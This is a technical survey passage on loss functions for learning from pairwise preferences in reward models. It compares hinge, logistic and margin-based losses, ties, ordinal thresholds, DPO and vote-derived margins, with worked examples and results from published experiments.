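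Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, worked out the consequences for bipartite ranking, where each item is either positive or negative, such as patients with or without a disease, and the scores should place positives above negatives. An item x is positive with probability η(x), so identical items can have different labels. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUC is highest when items with higher η get higher scores.

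They distinguished two properties of a loss:

- A loss is *calibrated* if, for any two items with different η considered alone, a tied or reversed order always has a higher expected loss than the best gap.
- It is *consistent* with AUC if, for every distribution of the data, scores that bring the expected loss to its minimum also bring AUC to its maximum.

The hinge loss is calibrated, because its best gap always has the right sign. Gao and Zhou proved that it is nevertheless inconsistent. (Uematsu and Lee had an earlier and longer proof, and *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) credits them with the result.)

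Three items are enough for the argument. Let m = 1, and let η be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 for items 1, 2 and 3. These values of η satisfy the conditions in their proof. The second column below includes only draws in which one item is positive and the other negative.

| Pair | Share favouring the first item | Best gap, hinge | Best gap, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 3 over 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.847 |
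| 3 over 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 1.253 |

If item 2 scores 1 above item 1 and item 3 scores 1 above item 2, then item 3 scores 2 above item 1, so the three hinge gaps cannot all hold. The logistic gaps add up, apart from rounding, because each is the difference between the two items' log odds, log[η/(1 − η)].

In this example the hinge loss is lowest with scores of 0, 0 and 1, which tie items 1 and 2. Labels that favour item 2 over item 1 have a weight of 0.30, and those that favour item 1 have a weight of 0.20, so lowering item 1 by a full margin would reduce the loss on that pair by 0.10. But it would also put item 3 two margins above item 1, and the labels that favour item 1 over item 3, with a weight of 0.12, would add 0.12 to the loss. If the three items are equally common, the tie gives an AUC of 0.612, while the best possible is 0.634. More data wouldn't close this gap, because it exists even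 at the exact minimum of the loss.

Gao and Zhou also showed that a loss is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet this condition. So does the q-norm hinge loss, max(0, 1 − D) raised to a power q greater than 1, even though its best gaps also conflict. With q = 2, the best gap is 2p − 1, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.56 for the three pairs, but the first two gaps would have to add up to the third.

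A smooth loss prevents the tie between items 1 and 2. When their scores are equal, they are equally far below item 3, so each label contributes a gradient of the same size for either item. Item 2 is positive more often, so the loss raises its score more. With the hinge loss, both gaps to item 3 are exactly at the bend, where the slope is undefined and any gradient size between 0 and 1 can balance the other terms. This size can differ between the two items, so their scores can stay equal even though item 2 is positive more often.

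Varying the margin rounds off that bend. Gao and Zhou's "general hinge loss" replaces it with a short parabola of half-width ε, which equals the average of hinge losses with margins spread evenly between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. They proved this loss consistent for every positive ε. In the three-item example, minimizing it scores item 2 above item 1 by 4ε/3, so margins between 0.9 and 1.1 give a gap of about 0.13. This order is correct, but when ε is very small the two items are almost tied, and a network trained on finite data could easily reverse them.

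Consistency is also a weak guarantee for the logistic loss. Under Gao and Zhou's bound, AUC falls short of its best value by at most twice the square root of the excess logistic loss. The bound therefore guarantees a shortfall of 0.01 or less only if the expected loss is within 0.000025 of its minimum.

### From labelled items to labelled pairs

Preference labels compare two responses without rating either as good or bad, so an annotator can prefer A to B and C to A. The negative result still applies, because annotators as a group can produce the same shares as in the bipartite example. Suppose they compare three responses to one prompt equally often and split 60–40, 70–30 and 78–22. Separating the lowest two responses by a margin would reduce the loss on the 60–40 pair by 0.20 but increase it on the 78–22 pair by 0.22, so a fixed-margin hinge loss gives them the same score here too. These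 shares follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the logistic loss recovers them.

The conflict requires at least three responses to the same prompt, as in InstructGPT's rankings of 4 to 9 responses. If every prompt has only two, no third score constrains the pair, and calibration is enough to order them correctly. Shared parameters can still create conflicts between prompts, but those depend on the network rather than on the arithmetic of three scores. A judge that compares two responses directly, without scoring each one, also avoids the conflict. Gao and Zhou noted that earlier work had found calibration both necessary and sufficient for ranking rules of this kind.

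The positive result for the logistic loss carries over less well to preference models because preference labels, unlike the item labels in bipartite ranking, don't guarantee that the log odds for the pairs add up. The log odds of preferring A to B and of preferring B to C may not sum to the log odds of preferring A to C.

When people always agree on which answer is better, a low average hinge loss guarantees that few pairs are wrongly ordered or tied. Each such pair has a loss of at least m, so their share is at most the average loss divided by m. With m = 0.25 and an average loss of 0.02, at most 8% of the pairs are wrongly ordered or tied. Gao and Zhou proved the equivalent for AUC with noise-free labels. The case without disagreement includes pairs that a developer builds so that one answer is certainly worse, if the construction works. With 75% agreement on every pair, the average loss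 cannot fall below m/2, so the same calculation guarantees only that the scores contradict no more than half of the labels.

Even unanimous labels don't help if the network can hardly separate the responses. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, considered pairs so similar that every network in a class gives both responses almost the same score. A network that scores all responses equally then has nearly the lowest achievable loss, although it fails to order the pair. They concluded that the standard losses offer no meaningful guarantee for such networks, and that a margin is necessary. However, their counterexample works for any continuous non-increasing loss, including max(0, m − D). A network that separates the pair avoids the problem, but writing m into the loss doesn't ensure that separation.

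### Uneven comparisons and the logistic loss

In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) found that the logistic, exponential and hinge losses are all inconsistent, a more negative result than Gao and Zhou's. The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. In Duchi and colleagues' setting, each example has a query, a set of results and a graph of weighted preferences among them, and the aim is to minimise the total weight of the preferences that the ranking contradicts. Preferences belong to pairs, as they do in preference data, and some pairs can have far more labels than others.

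One of their proofs uses the following proportions, written here as 100 labels on three responses:

- 25 labels prefer A to B, and none prefer B to A.
- 1 label prefers B to C, and none prefer C to B.
- 50 labels prefer A to C, and 24 prefer C to A.

The order A, B, C contradicts 24 labels, fewer than any other. The logistic loss instead puts C ahead of B, because it is lowest when A scores 3.26 above B and C scores 2.47 above B. The 25 unanimous labels push B far below A, the disputed labels keep C close to A, and the single label for B over C is too weak to change the result. The hinge loss with m = 1 is lowest when A scores 1 and B and C tie at 0. Both failures are small when measured by contradicted labels, since the logistic order contradicts 25 instead of 24. But a developer who needs to compare B and C gets the wrong answer, even though the only label comparing them directly was right.

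This example meets what Duchi and colleagues called a low-noise condition, because the net preference for A over C, 26 labels, is at least the sum of the net preferences for A over B and B over C. They proved that even under this condition, no convex pairwise loss of the usual kind is consistent. A second theorem extends the result to losses whose margin grows with the weight of the preference, so it also applies to computed margins. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) later strengthened both theorems.

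Without the low-noise condition, majority preferences can form cycles, and finding the order that contradicts the fewest preferences becomes NP-hard. Any convex loss that a computer can minimise efficiently is therefore unlikely to find that order in every case.

Their 2010 remedy, a linear loss with a penalty on the size of the scores, is consistent under the low-noise condition. With a quadratic penalty, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In this example the differences are 51 for A, −24 for B and −27 for C, which gives the right order. A hinge loss with a very large margin also becomes linear, so it would give the same ranking with a quadratic penalty. In a test on 100,000 film ratings, using the largest number of training pairs, the linear loss had a test error of 0.461, against 0.474 for both the hinge and the logistic loss.

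### What remains when Bradley-Terry fails

The 100 labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, unanimous preferences for A over B and for B over C would imply a near-certain preference for A over C, but only 68% of the labels on that pair agree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that logistic training in such cases finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed shares. The distance sums each pair's Kullback-Leibler divergence (the extra log loss from using the model's probability in place of the true share), weighted by how often the pair appears in the data.

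That weighting reverses B and C. Their pair supplies only 1% of the labels, so giving B an 8% chance of beating C adds little to the total loss. If each of the three pairs supplied a third of the labels, and annotators split as before within each pair, minimizing the logistic loss would score A 1.17 above B and B 1.17 above C. A developer's choice of which pairs to label can therefore change the order of the learned scores, even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

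Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data with 16 items and two sets of preferences. The first set followed the Bradley-Terry model. They altered the second so that it violated the model but had the same closest-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to those scores in both cases. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second, and some of the second error would remain even with unlimited data. They also warned that Bradley-Terry may fit poorly when someone makes the preferred response by editing the dispreferred one, a common way to construct contrastive pairs.

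Collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority vote reduces the noise. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) proved that with enough votes per example, majority voting makes a wide class of losses, including the binary hinge loss, consistent for classification. They also proved that when three or more items are ranked by how often each one wins, no convex loss on single comparisons is consistent, but fitting scores to win frequencies from several comparisons can be.

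In the 60–40, 70–30 and 78–22 example, even three votes per pair are enough for the hinge loss to put all three responses in the right order. The majority of three annotators favours the better response 65%, 78% and 87% of the time, so separating the lowest two responses now lowers the loss by 0.30 and raises it by 0.13. Majority voting discards how close each vote was, but the minimum of a fixed-margin hinge loss would not have reflected that anyway.

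## Margins inside the logistic loss

The logistic loss reflects how far people agree, while the hinge loss lets a developer choose how far apart two scores should be. Subtracting the margin from the score gap inside the logistic loss gives some of both:

−log sigmoid(D − m) = log(1 + exp(m − D))

Meta introduced this form to reward modelling with Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, and used larger margins for stronger preferences. Its graph is the plain logistic loss shifted right by m. When a pair's gap equals its margin, the loss is 0.69 and the push is 0.5, the same as for equal scores under the plain loss.

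### A sharpened softplus becomes the hinge

The function log(1 + exp(z)), known as softplus, is a rounded version of max(0, z). A factor k makes its bend sharper:

(1/k) log(1 + exp(k(m − D)))

This softplus curve lies above the hinge loss max(0, m − D) by (1/k) log(1 + exp(−k|m − D|)). The difference is largest at the bend, D = m, where the hinge loss is zero and the softplus is 0.69/k, so the difference shrinks to zero everywhere as k grows. Its largest value is 0.69 with k = 1, 0.07 with k = 10 and 0.007 with k = 100.

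Raising the margin has a similar effect if the network can rescale its scores. Substituting D = mG gives

log(1 + exp(m − D)) = m · (1/m) log(1 + exp(m(1 − G)))

which is m times a softplus with k = m and a margin of 1 on the rescaled gap G. At m = 10, the bend is narrow compared with the margin and the loss is almost a hinge. A single fixed margin therefore does more here than in the hinge loss, where it only sets the unit of the scores. The logistic curve already has a unit, since a gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and the size of m relative to that unit changes the shape of the loss.

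### The best gap for a contested pair

Suppose again that a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, and that every label on the pair has the same margin m. The average loss is

p · log(1 + exp(m − D)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + exp(m + D))

Setting the derivative to zero gives p · sigmoid(m − D) = (1 − p) · sigmoid(m + D), which is a quadratic equation in exp(D):

(1 − p) · exp(2D) − (2p − 1) · exp(m) · exp(D) − p = 0

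With p = 0.75 and m = 1, the positive root is exp(D) = 5.94, so the best gap D is about 1.78, compared with 1.10 without a margin.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

The gaps still increase with agreement, which they do not under the hinge loss, but they are no longer log odds. Applying the sigmoid to a gap of 1.78, as is usual, implies that 86% of people prefer A when only 75% do. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by about 35 with the margin, compared with 9 without it. Changing β cannot fully correct this because the margin inflates the gaps unevenly. A margin of 1 multiplies the best gap by 1.8 at 55% agreement and by 1.3 at 95%.

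For large m, the best gap approaches m + log[(2p − 1)/(1 − p)]. The second term does not grow with m, so the effect of differences in agreement on the gap becomes small relative to the margin, as the hinge limit implies.

The margin also makes the best score gaps for different pairs inconsistent with one another. For the three responses with pairwise splits of 60–40, 70–30 and 78–22, the best gaps with m = 1 are 0.73, 1.43 and 1.98. The first two add up to 2.16 rather than 1.98, so no set of scores can give all three pairs their best gap, although the smooth loss curve still keeps the lowest two responses from tying.

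### A likelihood for comparisons with ties

The subtractive form is a proper likelihood for an experiment in which judges may call a tie. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to such comparisons in 1967. If A and B have strengths a and b, their model says

P(A beats B) = a / (a + θb)

where θ is at least 1 and sets how often ties occur. Writing the strengths as exponentials of the scores turns this into

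P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−D)) = sigmoid(D − log θ)

So −log sigmoid(D − m) is exactly the negative log-likelihood of a strict preference, with m = log θ. The remaining probability belongs to the tie:

P(tie) = 1 − sigmoid(D − m) − sigmoid(−D − m)

One can picture a judge who sees the true gap plus some noise and names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds m. If m = 1 and the two responses are equally good, each wins 27% of the time and the judge calls a tie the other 46%.

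Many preference datasets contain no ties, either because annotators had to pick a winner or because the developers dropped undecided pairs. The loss then lacks the tie term, −log P(tie), which would pull the scores of tied responses together. Without this term, fitting m would give zero, because a larger m always lowers the likelihood of strict preferences.

Suppose the true gap is 0.76 and m = 1. Out of 100 judges, about 44 would prefer A, 15 would prefer B and 41 would call a tie. Training on all 100 judgments with the tie term recovers the gap of 0.76. If the developer discards the ties, 75% of the remaining labels favour A, and the subtractive loss gives a gap of 1.78, more than twice the true value. The plain logistic loss gives 1.10, which is closer. The correct loss for data with the ties removed divides sigmoid(D − m) by the probability that there was no tie. In tie-free data, a margin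 is therefore a choice about how far apart the scores should be, and its value has to come from a source other than the labels, such as a table of grades or the disagreement between several models.

### Multiplying the loss instead

Some authors also use the word "margin" for a number in front of the loss:

−m log sigmoid(D)

Multiplying a pair's loss by m weights the pair, so m = 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. If every label on a pair has the same factor, the best gap is still the log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], because the factor cancels when the derivative is set to zero. The weight can still change the learned scores where pairs conflict, just as labelling some pairs more often than others can.

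The multiplicative and subtractive forms differ most when a few annotators have strong preferences. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and one finds B much better, with m = 1 for the slight preferences and m = 10 for the strong one. The multiplicative loss is lowest at D = log(3/10), or −1.20, so the single annotator outweighs the other three. The subtractive loss is lowest at D = 1.69, with A still ahead. In the subtractive form, the gradient of one label's loss with respect to D never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and at equal scores it is at least 0.5 for any nonnegative margin. Nonnegative margins therefore cannot overturn a majority of more than two to one.

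The values 1 and 10 come from INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from 2024. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o compare the two answers in each pair. They set m to 1 if the preferred answer was slightly better, 3 if it was better and 10 if it was much better.

The 2026 paper used the same values in a baseline it calls a Bradley-Terry model "with margin", although its formula multiplies the loss by them. Six experts had graded responses in role-play dialogues as good, normal or bad. The factor was 1 for pairs with the same grade, 3 for pairs one grade apart, and 10 for pairs of a good and a bad response. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 31,000 role-play examples, the factors raised pair accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When the training data also included an equal amount of general preference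 data, the gain was larger, from 73.8% to 75.3%. The share of questions on which the top-scored answer was a good one rose from 48.6% to 49.3% in the first setting and from 51.2% to 53.4% in the second. The gains are consistent in direction but could partly be chance, because each of those shares has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 500 test questions.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes another way to use the grades. During training, its model gives each response a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9 instead of a single score, based on the language model's probabilities for those digits. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the preferred response draws the higher rating. Equal ratings count as failures, so two responses with identical distributions can reach a probability of at most 4/9. This builds in an allowance for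 ties much like Rao and Kupper's. A second version assigns each grade a part of the scale: 1–3 for bad, 4–6 for normal and 7–9 for good.

The first version, which uses no grades, matched the weighted Bradley-Terry loss on the average of the paper's four role-play measures, scoring 64.3 against 64.2 on role-play data alone and 68.1 against 67.9 on the mixed data. The version with grades scored 65.4 and 70.2. At least on this test, training on how good each response was helped more than giving extra weight to pairs that were far apart.

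### Three losses on the same 6,766 pairs

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the plain, subtractive and multiplicative losses. For each prompt, three to five annotators compared two responses and rated one "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie. Agreement on the raw labels was only moderate, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

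The researchers therefore kept the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They removed the 10% of pairs on which those three labels were more than two points apart, and a further 22% whose rounded average was zero. That raised κ to 0.878 and left 6,766 training pairs with strengths of 1, 2 or 3. The filtering also removed the pairs closest to ties, and the Rao-Kupper reading depends on those pairs.

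They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one pass over these pairs, about 53 steps, because longer training overfitted. They used each strength as m, which is the margin in the subtractive loss, which they called Margin BT, and the factor in the multiplicative loss, Scaled BT. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. In the last column, training began from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings and scored 93.0 without training on these pairs.

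| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, from helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Subtractive | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplicative | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The subtractive margin left the overall score unchanged, but it raised safety by 4.1 points and lowered reasoning by 3.1. The multiplicative loss gave the highest overall score from both starting points. Extrapolating from the helpfulness model through the model trained with this loss then brought the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

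Wang and colleagues gave several reasons for this result. The multiplicative loss does not assume that the gap is at least as large as the margin. It also gives more weight to strong preferences, where they expected fewer annotation errors. They calculated both losses for a range of gaps to show the difference. The table below gives the values for a pair labelled "much better" (m = 3), together with the push each loss exerts on the gap.

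| Score gap D | Subtractive loss | Subtractive push | Multiplicative loss | Multiplicative push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 9.15 | 2.86 |

They argued that the high subtractive loss in the second row, 2.13 for a pair already in the right order, could lead the model away from a correct prediction. This is unlikely, because at D = 1 the two losses push almost equally hard, and both push towards a wider gap. Any harm would have to come indirectly, through the parameters that this pair shares with others.

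The larger difference is in the bottom two rows. At D = −1, the gradient for a "much better" pair is only 1.1 times as large as for a "slightly better" pair under the subtractive loss, but 3 times as large under the multiplicative one. In the subtractive loss, preference strength mainly widens the score gap in pairs that are already in the right order. RewardBench measures only the order, which may be why the margins did not help there.

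The researchers searched over learning rates but tested only one set of margins, 1, 2 and 3, which they also used as weights. A weight of 3 makes a pair count three times as much as a weight of 1, while a margin of 3 is a reward gap that corresponds to 95% agreement under the Bradley-Terry model. Margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have represented the labels just as faithfully.

The scores are also somewhat noisy. Each is the highest RewardBench score among up to 12 checkpoints. The 93.7 model scored 93.3 when retrained without the 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, a drop equal to more than half of the multiplicative loss's 0.7-point lead over the subtractive one. Keeping the pairs with widely spread labels lowered the score by one point, about as much as the choice of loss changed it.

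Wang and colleagues also used the three losses in DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rates were 52.8% for the plain loss, 52.6% for the subtractive and 52.9% for the multiplicative, with confidence intervals of nearly ±3 points. The differences on two other tests were also small.

### Learning the thresholds from the data

If nobody knows the right margin for "much better", developers could estimate it during training. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) objected that hand-set margins and weights aren't based on a model of how annotators choose a grade, and that developers have to retune them whenever the number or definition of the grades changes. The paper instead treats the grade as the outcome of an ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

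For the three grades in HelpSteer2, the symmetric version of the method learns thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃ along with the scores. The probability that an annotator calls y⁺ at least "slightly better" is sigmoid(D − t₁), at least "better" is sigmoid(D − t₂), and "much better" is sigmoid(D − t₃). A gap D between −t₁ and t₁ corresponds to a tie. When the other response wins, the same thresholds apply with their signs reversed. With a single grade, this is the Rao-Kupper model with m = t₁.

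The negative log-likelihood of the label "better" is then

−log[sigmoid(D − t₂) − sigmoid(D − t₃)]

The second sigmoid limits how large a gap the loss favors. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the loss for a single "slightly better" label is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between the first two thresholds, and the loss for "better" is lowest at 2.25. Only the loss for "much better" keeps falling as the gap grows. A subtractive margin removes the limit for the other grades. Its loss for "better", −log sigmoid(D − t₂), is the negative log-probability that the response is at least "better", so graded margins correspond to a probability model that treats every grade as a minimum. Fitting that model cannot determine the thresholds, because lowering them always improves the fit.

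The alternative all-threshold loss adds up a separate logistic term for every threshold. For the label "better", five terms push the gap above t₂ and the thresholds below it, and one term pushes it below t₃. A gap on the wrong side of several thresholds is penalised for each. (The formula in the paper puts "slightly better" in the same band as a tie, which contradicts its own likelihood. The description here uses the likelihood's bands.)

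Learning the thresholds brings back the problem of scale. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if every training gap lies in its correct band, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite optimum exists. In their training runs, the thresholds kept growing until they added a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. One number, λ, must therefore still be set by hand, but it does not have to change with each grade.

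The experiments trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. The table averages results across the six combinations of model and dataset, and includes RM-Bench, a second test of pair accuracy. The soft-label loss turns each grade into a probability that the preferred response is better, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

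| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Multiplicative | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Subtractive | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Likelihood, separate thresholds for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric likelihood was best on average and came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The other two ordinal losses did no better than hand-set margins, so learning thresholds alone doesn't explain the lead. All the runs used one random seed. The results also weaken the case for the multiplicative loss, which beat the subtractive one in 5 of 6 comparisons on RewardBench but only 2 of 6 on RM-Bench.

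Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with the plain logistic loss on RewardBench. The number of misordered pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in misordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. They presented the smaller gap as evidence that the remaining errors are less confident. But the penalty on the thresholds also holds down the scores. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.7 would have shrunk its average gap just as much without correcting any errors, so the drop in the number of errors is the better evidence.

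The learned thresholds can also predict an annotator's grade. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model chose the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. Thresholds fitted to the subtractive model after training scored 16.1% and 48.7%, and the multiplicative and soft-label models did no better. These are weak baselines, given the mix of grades in Wang and colleagues' full dataset. Before filtering, about 22% of its pairs had no overall preference and another 33% had a slight one. If the test pairs have a similar mix, a program that always answered "equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time.

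In another test, the researchers shifted training labels by one grade. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. They credited the thresholds with absorbing the shift. The result also suggests that a model can order pairs correctly without precise information about preference strength.

### DPO as a margin loss

DPO already contains a subtractive margin. Let δ be log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), the log odds with which the language model being trained favours the preferred response, and let δ₀ be the same quantity for the reference model π₀. The DPO loss is −log sigmoid(βδ − βδ₀), so βδ₀ takes the place of m. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, showed that dividing this loss by β and letting β grow gives max(0, δ₀ − δ), a hinge loss with target δ₀. The target is negative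 if the reference model favours the worse response. With δ₀ = −5, a trained model at δ = −2 has passed its target, even though it still gives the worse response about seven times the probability of the better one. But at a typical β of 0.1, DPO is far from this limit, and the gradient with respect to βδ at that point still has magnitude 0.43, compared with 0.50 at the start of training. Yang and colleagues raised the target by subtracting a further margin, γ[1/π₀(y⁺|x) + 1/π₀(y⁻|x)], where γ sets its strength. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% to 26.6%. The extra margin seems to have helped, but these scores do not show whether the gain came from the pairs with negative targets.

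## Margins computed from votes, grades and other human signals

The margin that DPO takes from its reference model may have little to do with how much people prefer one response to another. Developers who want the margin to follow preference strength need a signal from people. The vote count on a question-and-answer site is often the cheapest such signal because it already exists.

### Votes on a logarithmic scale

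With v⁺ votes for the better answer and v⁻ for the worse, the vote formula of Rosset and colleagues is

m = log₁₀(v⁺ / v⁻)

Suppose a question has three answers with 100, 10 and 2 votes.

| Pair | Vote ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 over 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 over 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 100 over 2 | 50 | 1.70 |

The first two margins add up to the third because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, log₁₀ v⁺ − log₁₀ v⁻. If each answer's score is the logarithm of its votes (2, 1 and 0.30 here), all three score gaps equal their margins exactly, so the direct comparison of the best and worst answers requires the same gap as the two comparisons with the middle answer combined. This consistency is useful because the team put all the pairs from a question into the same batch.

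Many other formulas lack this property. If the margin were a tenth of the vote ratio, the three pairs would need gaps of 1, 0.5 and 5. The outer gap would exceed the sum of the two inner margins by 3.5, so the network would have to widen the inner gaps beyond what the votes on those pairs justify. Plain vote differences do add up (90 + 8 = 98), but they depend on traffic. If ten times as many visitors give every answer ten times as many votes, the differences grow tenfold while the ratios stay the same. Among margins that depend only on the ratio and increase with it, only the logarithm adds up along a chain.

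The base of the logarithm is arbitrary and sets the margin's unit, but it matters when some pairs have a constant margin instead. The team's constant of 0.25 for machine-written pairs corresponds to a vote ratio of about 1.8 in base 10, but would correspond to only 1.3 with natural logarithms.

The vote margin is also loosely connected to the Bradley-Terry model. If each vote were a choice between the two answers, counts of 100 and 10 would mean that 91% of voters preferred the first, with log odds of 2.30. The margin is those log odds divided by 2.30. A margin computed from votes therefore lets the hinge loss reflect how much people agree, which a fixed margin cannot do. But votes are not strictly choices between two answers, because a site's users can upvote both or neither. When annotators compared the most upvoted answer with the worst one on 134 pairs, they preferred the most upvoted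 answer 79% of the time, or odds of about 4 to 1. The margin probably overstated the preference for any pair in that sample with a vote ratio of 10 or more.

### Zero votes, early votes and traffic

If the worse answer's vote total is zero, the ratio is infinite. If the total is negative, because the answer got more downvotes than upvotes, the logarithm is undefined. The team kept questions on which at least one answer had a positive total and at least one pair of answers differed by 30% or more (a margin of at least 0.11). That filter alone does not exclude answers with zero or negative totals.

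Adding 1 to both counts keeps the margin defined when a count is zero, and margins remain additive. Two votes against none then gives log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. The change reduces margins more when the counts are small. The margin for 10 votes over 2 falls from 0.70 to 0.56, while the margin for 100 over 10 falls only from 1.00 to 0.96. The effect of traffic no longer cancels exactly, and negative totals still need a separate rule, such as counting them as zero.

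Shrinking the margins for small counts is reasonable because a ratio of small counts is unreliable. Votes of 2 to 1 and 200 to 100 both give a margin of 0.30. If votes arrive independently, the standard error of that margin is 0.43 · √(1/v⁺ + 1/v⁻), which is 0.53 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. Adding 1 to each count lowers the first margin to 0.18 and hardly changes the second.

Votes are not independent, though. Rosset and colleagues acknowledged that an answer's position and presentation influence voters, and that popular answers attract further votes regardless of quality. In an extreme case, known as Pólya's urn, two equally good answers start with one vote each, and every new voter picks one with a probability proportional to the votes it already has. After many votes, the first answer's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In 18% of such pairs, one answer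 ends up with more than ten times the other's votes, which gives a margin above 1. In 72%, the margin exceeds 0.25. The effect on actual sites must be weaker because real voters read the answers, but more traffic would not remove it.

Unequal exposure causes a similar error. If an answer's votes equal its views multiplied by the share of viewers who upvote it, the margin between two answers includes the logarithm of the ratio of their views. An answer that three times as many people saw, perhaps because its author posted it first, gets a margin of about 0.48 (log10 3) over an equally good rival. Traffic to the whole question cancels in the ratio, so only differences in views between the answers cause this error. A developer with view counts for each answer could subtract this term.

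### An earlier use of votes without a margin

Rosset and colleagues described their formula as in line with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). That paper used a logarithm of votes only to choose and order the pairs. It gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with negative vote totals got −1.

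Without the bonus for acceptance, answers with 100, 10 and 2 votes have values of 7, 3 and 2. The team sampled two answers with different values from each question and trained on the plain logistic loss, so a pair with values 7 and 2 got the same kind of label as a pair with values 3 and 2. Rounding acted as a crude filter on which answers could be paired. Answers with 5 and 10 votes both round to 3, so they could not form a pair unless the asker had accepted one of them, but answers with 10 and 11 votes could because they round to different values.

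Askell and colleagues turned each ranked pair into two new pairs that, instead of comparing two answers, compared the same answer under different labels. The better answer had to score higher with the label "good" than with "bad", and the worse answer the reverse. Preference models pre-trained on these pairs and then fine-tuned on other tasks were more accurate than models pre-trained on the ranked pairs, by about 5 points with 500 pairs from the new task and 2 points with 5,000. They attributed this to models having to unlearn part of the first ranking when the next task ranks answers differently. If they are right, vote margins could make adaptation harder still, since they fix distances as well as order, but the experiment did not test this because it had no margins.

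### Grades and margins in Llama 2

New responses have no crowd votes, so developers can ask annotators to grade how strongly they prefer one response to another. The annotators for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons on helpfulness and safety. For the helpfulness reward model, the researchers tried two sets of margins in the logistic loss and measured pair accuracy for each grade.

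| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy, no margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy, small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy, large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

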